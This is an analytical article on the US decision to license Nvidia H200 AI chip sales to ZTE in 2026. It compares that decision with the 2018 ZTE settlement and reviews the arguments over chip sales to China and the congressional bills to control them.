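### Does a buyer's record still matter?

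ZTE hid American goods in shipments to Iran, lied to investigators about it, and lied again while on probation. If BIS will still let ZTE buy advanced AI chips, past violations seem unlikely to disqualify any buyer. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports also doesn't include a buyer's past violations among its criteria.

Information from Congress about other buyers adds to the concern. According to Inquisitr, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD listed the risk of diversion as "low". Its chairman, Brian Mast, said Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, the two companies with empty offices, and called both of them "fake companies". Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved licences "with little scrutiny". Neither man was referring to ZTE, which does not appear in the licensing records that Mast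 released. But a "low" rating would be hard to defend for ZTE, because it spent six years diverting goods to Iran.

For most of the period, ZTE's record did not keep it from buying such chips, although this interpretation assumes that it did. The measures aimed at ZTE interrupted its American supplies for about two weeks in 2016 and for 89 days in 2018. The US government first required licences for Nvidia's best data-centre chips in late August 2022, when it notified Nvidia directly, and made the controls general that October. Until that August, ZTE could presumably have bought the chips like any other Chinese company. From then until December 2025, the chip controls shut out both ZTE and companies with clean records.

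The licence therefore supports only the narrower claim that a serious record of violations does not automatically disqualify a buyer. Its approval alone can't show how much weight BIS gave to ZTE's past, which may have led BIS to approve fewer chips than ZTE wanted or set stricter conditions. To judge this, outsiders would need to see the licence or find similar companies that BIS refused.

### ZTE as one buyer among many

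The timing fits a simpler explanation, that ZTE got its licence because BIS had started licensing H200s to Chinese companies in general. BIS had cleared about ten buyers by May 2026 and reportedly about two dozen by November. The July approvals extended the known group beyond China's largest internet companies and electronics distributors, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show*. One would expect this if the biggest customers came first.

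The easing also began before the December decision on the H200. Trump had already let Nvidia resume sales of the much weaker H20 in July 2025, as Kurtenbach reported in *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (2025).

However, the new policy allowed BIS to license ZTE but did not require it to. By May, BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, which suggests that approval was not automatic. That figure is better evidence of how many chips BIS allowed than of which buyers it accepted, since Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for. ZTE's licence needed no special decision if BIS approved nearly every company that applied, but if it turned many away, someone must have preferred ZTE to companies with better records.

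The US has tightened other chip controls. On 16 November 2026, Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from leasing Nvidia computing power at data centres in third countries, Inquisitr reported. BIS said the Treasury and the White House National Security Council had written the rule. The shift that benefited ZTE is therefore best described as a decision to let China buy one older class of chip, rather than a general loosening of the controls.

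### Had ZTE earned its access?

No US official is known to have defended the licence by arguing that ZTE had already been punished for its offences. But that argument follows from what Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in 2018, when he presented that year's settlement as a stronger deterrent than the one it replaced.

ZTE has paid about $1.89 billion and replaced its leadership. Until June 2028, it must also work with an overseer chosen by BIS and accept inspections, and it could lose $400 million and be banned for ten years if it breaks the rules. Alibaba and Tencent are not known to have accepted similar terms. ZTE is also much easier to find and punish than New Matrix, whose supposed landlord had no record of the company.

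The dates also support this argument. If Trump had left the 2018 ban in force, it would have expired in March 2025, 16 months before Reuters reported the licence. ZTE's original probation would have ended a year before that. If ZTE had survived, it could have sought H200s in 2026 without a BIS overseer, money in escrow or a suspended ban. In that sense, the 2018 deal gave the United States more control over ZTE in 2026 than the ban would have.

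But outsiders can't check how well that control works, because the overseers' reports are confidential. The unresolved bribery investigation is a more specific problem. In December 2025, one Reuters source said the Commerce Department was examining whether the alleged bribery broke the 2018 settlement. Commerce then licensed ZTE to buy H200s, apparently within the next seven months. Unless it had finished that examination, it was still considering whether to punish ZTE for breaking the settlement when it approved the sale.

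The supervision may also end too early. Data-centre chips often run for several years, so any H200s that reached ZTE in late 2026 would probably still be in use when its probation ends. After that, BIS would have to rely on the conditions in the licence.

Judging by public information, ZTE does not seem to have received easier treatment than other Chinese buyers, and BIS can monitor it more closely. This rebuts the charge that BIS favoured ZTE, but not the broader objection that BIS was too lenient with all of these buyers.

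### Has enforcement become a bargaining chip?

Senate Democrats and the Wisconsin Project objected in 2018 to bargaining over ZTE's punishment. They have some reason to feel vindicated by the H200 decision, because it too came after Trump had talked to China's president.

After meeting Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed China's purchases of American chips, though not Nvidia's Blackwell models, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). He announced the H200 sales on 8 December. In January his AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed a bill by Mast that would give Congress a say over such sales. Sacks endorsed a social media complaint that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to an article carried by ArcaMax. The White House evidently wanted to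 keep its freedom to decide what China could buy.

Still, the licence differs from Trump's 2018 intervention, which undid a punishment BIS had imposed four weeks earlier for violations ZTE admitted. ZTE was no longer under an active ban when BIS approved its purchase in 2026. Nobody has reported that Xi asked for the licence or that Trump knew about it. Beijing first blocked H200s and then rationed them, which suggests it hadn't bargained for them.

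The evidence that chip sales have become part of the wider bargaining with China is therefore stronger than the evidence that enforcement has. Commerce's handling of the bribery allegations will be a more direct test of whether enforcement has too. If Commerce found that ZTE had breached its probation and left the breach unpunished to please Beijing, it would be repeating what the critics objected to in 2018.

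### How 2018 and 2026 compare

| | June 2018 settlement | 2026 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Trump told Commerce to find a solution, and BIS settled with ZTE | BIS, under a policy Trump had announced for all approved buyers |
| Grounds | Officially, tougher terms and better oversight; Trump also cited American suppliers and a favour to Xi | None published for ZTE; for H200 sales in general, American jobs and competition with Huawei |
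| What ZTE gained | Access to American goods in general | Permission to buy an unknown number of H200s |
| Safeguards | Fine, escrow, new leadership, BIS's overseer and a suspended ban | The remaining 2018 obligations and the January rule's conditions, plus any set in the licence |
| Response in Congress | The Senate voted to restore the ban, then negotiators dropped the measure | Bills to control AI chip sales to all Chinese buyers |

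The 2018 decision mattered far more to ZTE than the 2026 licence, because the company could barely operate without American parts. It does not depend on H200s in that way, and it is not known to have received any.

Trump's role is also much less clear in 2026 than in 2018, when he intervened for ZTE by name. The official most likely to have known about the H200 licence is Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who reportedly insisted on reviewing nearly every licence.

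Outsiders could judge the 2018 deal much more easily than the 2026 licence. BIS published the settlement, so lawmakers could argue over its terms within days. The licence became public only because someone showed documents to Reuters, and its terms are still secret. US law generally keeps licensing information confidential unless withholding it would be against the national interest, but Congress can obtain it. While the administration was preparing to approve AI chip sales, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, used the 2018 export control law to demand the relevant records from Kessler, according to Meeks's office.

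### The case for selling H200s to China

Supporters say the sales will help the United States stay dominant in AI. If Chinese companies build their systems around Nvidia's chips and software, they will find it harder to switch to Huawei's. Huawei would then have fewer customers and less money to improve its chips, while Nvidia would have more of both.

Whether this works depends on Beijing, which has tried to prevent it. In July 2026, China was planning to let its largest AI companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than half the number they had requested, according to *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) by the research firm Trivium China. The companies would be allowed to use the chips only to train models, and would have to run the finished models on Chinese processors. Trivium called this a "just enough" approach.

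Under that plan, Chinese companies would use American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst and buy Chinese ones for the rest. Huawei would lose little business, and Chinese AI developers would still get better models. This seriously weakens the argument that sales slow China's chipmakers. Rationed sales leave Huawei with most of the market anyway, so supporters could not help their case much by replying that a ban would leave it with all of it.

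Nvidia's revenue from H200s and related chips in China was $2.4 billion in a single quarter, according to Inquisitr. If the 25% charge had applied to all of those sales, the US government would have received about $600 million.

That revenue is hard to reconcile with the report that 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, the price would have been $4,000 each, but an H200 normally sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may have recorded many of the sales in another quarter, or the reported number of chips may be too high. The income may not last, since Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences and has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

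### The case against

Opponents worry most about military use, and there is direct evidence that Chinese military institutions want H200s. In August 2025, before Trump allowed the sales, the air force's medical university in Xi'an invited bids to supply eight H200s to train language models for medical AI and research on monitoring biological threats. Beihang University, which has a history of defence research and is under US sanctions, later sought to rent H200-level computing power, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

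These requests weaken Nvidia's argument that China's armed forces would be foolish to depend on American technology, because at least one part of them was trying to buy it. Eight chips are only about enough to fill one server, though, and medical research is far from the most alarming military use. Beihang's request shows why the January rule's ban on remote access for military users matters, since a university can rent computing power without handling a chip.

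Diversion is another concern. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules. Legal H200 sales would remove only part of the demand for smuggled chips, because smugglers offer Blackwell chips, which Chinese buyers can't get legally.

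Warren put some of the blame on the government. She told the hearing that one of the main questions was how Huang had spent years putting national security at risk for profit "and why our government let him do that" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The broadest objection is that the chips will help China catch up in AI. At a House hearing in January, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that better access to American chips could greatly speed up China's civilian and military AI, though they did not think it was about to overtake the United States. Mast said China would "likely overtake us" if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)).

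In April, after a classified briefing by the CIA and other agencies, Mast and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, said that controls on AI chips had strengthened America's lead. Their statement (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) contradicts the view of some White House officials that the earlier controls had largely failed. The two chairmen may have seen good evidence, but the public cannot check it, and both had already backed a bill for tighter controls.

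Beijing's rationing is more telling, because it was prepared to make an exception for training even though it discourages dependence on American chips. It must therefore think that H200s would help Chinese developers considerably, and on this point the opponents have the better argument. But the practical harm depends on how many chips Chinese companies can use, and so far Beijing has kept that number low.

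### Congress tries to take control of chip sales

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, 11 days after Trump's announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would require the government to notify Congress before any sale to adversaries of an AI chip at least as capable as the H20. Lawmakers would have 30 days to review the sale. Mast compared this process to the one for arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976.

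Most Republicans avoided criticising Trump's decision in public, but two people familiar with the matter said unease was growing in private (Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026)). On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, despite White House opposition (Roll Call (2026)). The bill's sponsors included the chairmen of the House committees on intelligence and on competition with China (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026)).

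The same committee also approved the Chip Security Act, which would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. Mast argued that the United States needed confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military" (House Foreign Affairs Committee). Such monitoring could help with a buyer like ZTE, which might sell H200s inside servers to customers that BIS doesn't supervise.

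### What the AI OVERWATCH Act could mean for ZTE

In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) proposed adding a detailed version of the AI OVERWATCH Act to the House's annual defence bill. It would cancel every existing licence to supply AI chips like the H200 to companies based in China, such as ZTE. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until two weeks after the government sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

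Even after that, ZTE would struggle to get a licence. Officials would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" directly or indirectly support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, and that the US government had no information to the contrary.

The listed countries include Iran and North Korea. ZTE agreed in 2010 to supply an Iranian telephone company with a surveillance system, and US prosecutors recorded this in the statement of facts that ZTE signed. Officials would have a weak argument that the certification applied only to ZTE Kangxun, the unit with the H200 licence, because that unit bought American goods for the same Iranian trade. Mast's text would therefore take a buyer's past into account in a way that the January rule does not.

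Congress could block a licence only by passing a joint resolution within 30 days, or 60 days for some summer applications. The president could veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to stop arms sales to Saudi Arabia. The certification would probably restrain BIS more than the threat of a vote in Congress.

### Where the bills stand

On 15 July, the day after the ZTE report, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) announced that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had got the Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Mast had already proposed his text for the House version in June. China called the plan to add export controls to the bill a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

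Others wanted to keep chip controls out of the bill. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued that this would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. In 2025, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip-control bill, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence package. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting the act.

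Supporters of controls are much closer to success this time. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He also accepted the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. His committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

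Neither the AI OVERWATCH Act nor the Chip Security Act had become law by 4 December. Congressional leaders were expected to publish the combined defence bill within days, and both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill. But in 2018 the Senate included a measure to restore the ZTE ban in its defence bill, and negotiators removed it.

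The version Faisal described seems milder than Mast's June text. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, whereas the June text set no end date. Congress would get 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips, including the H200. Faisal did not mention the clause cancelling existing licences. If negotiators have dropped it, ZTE could keep its permission to buy H200s even after the Act became law.
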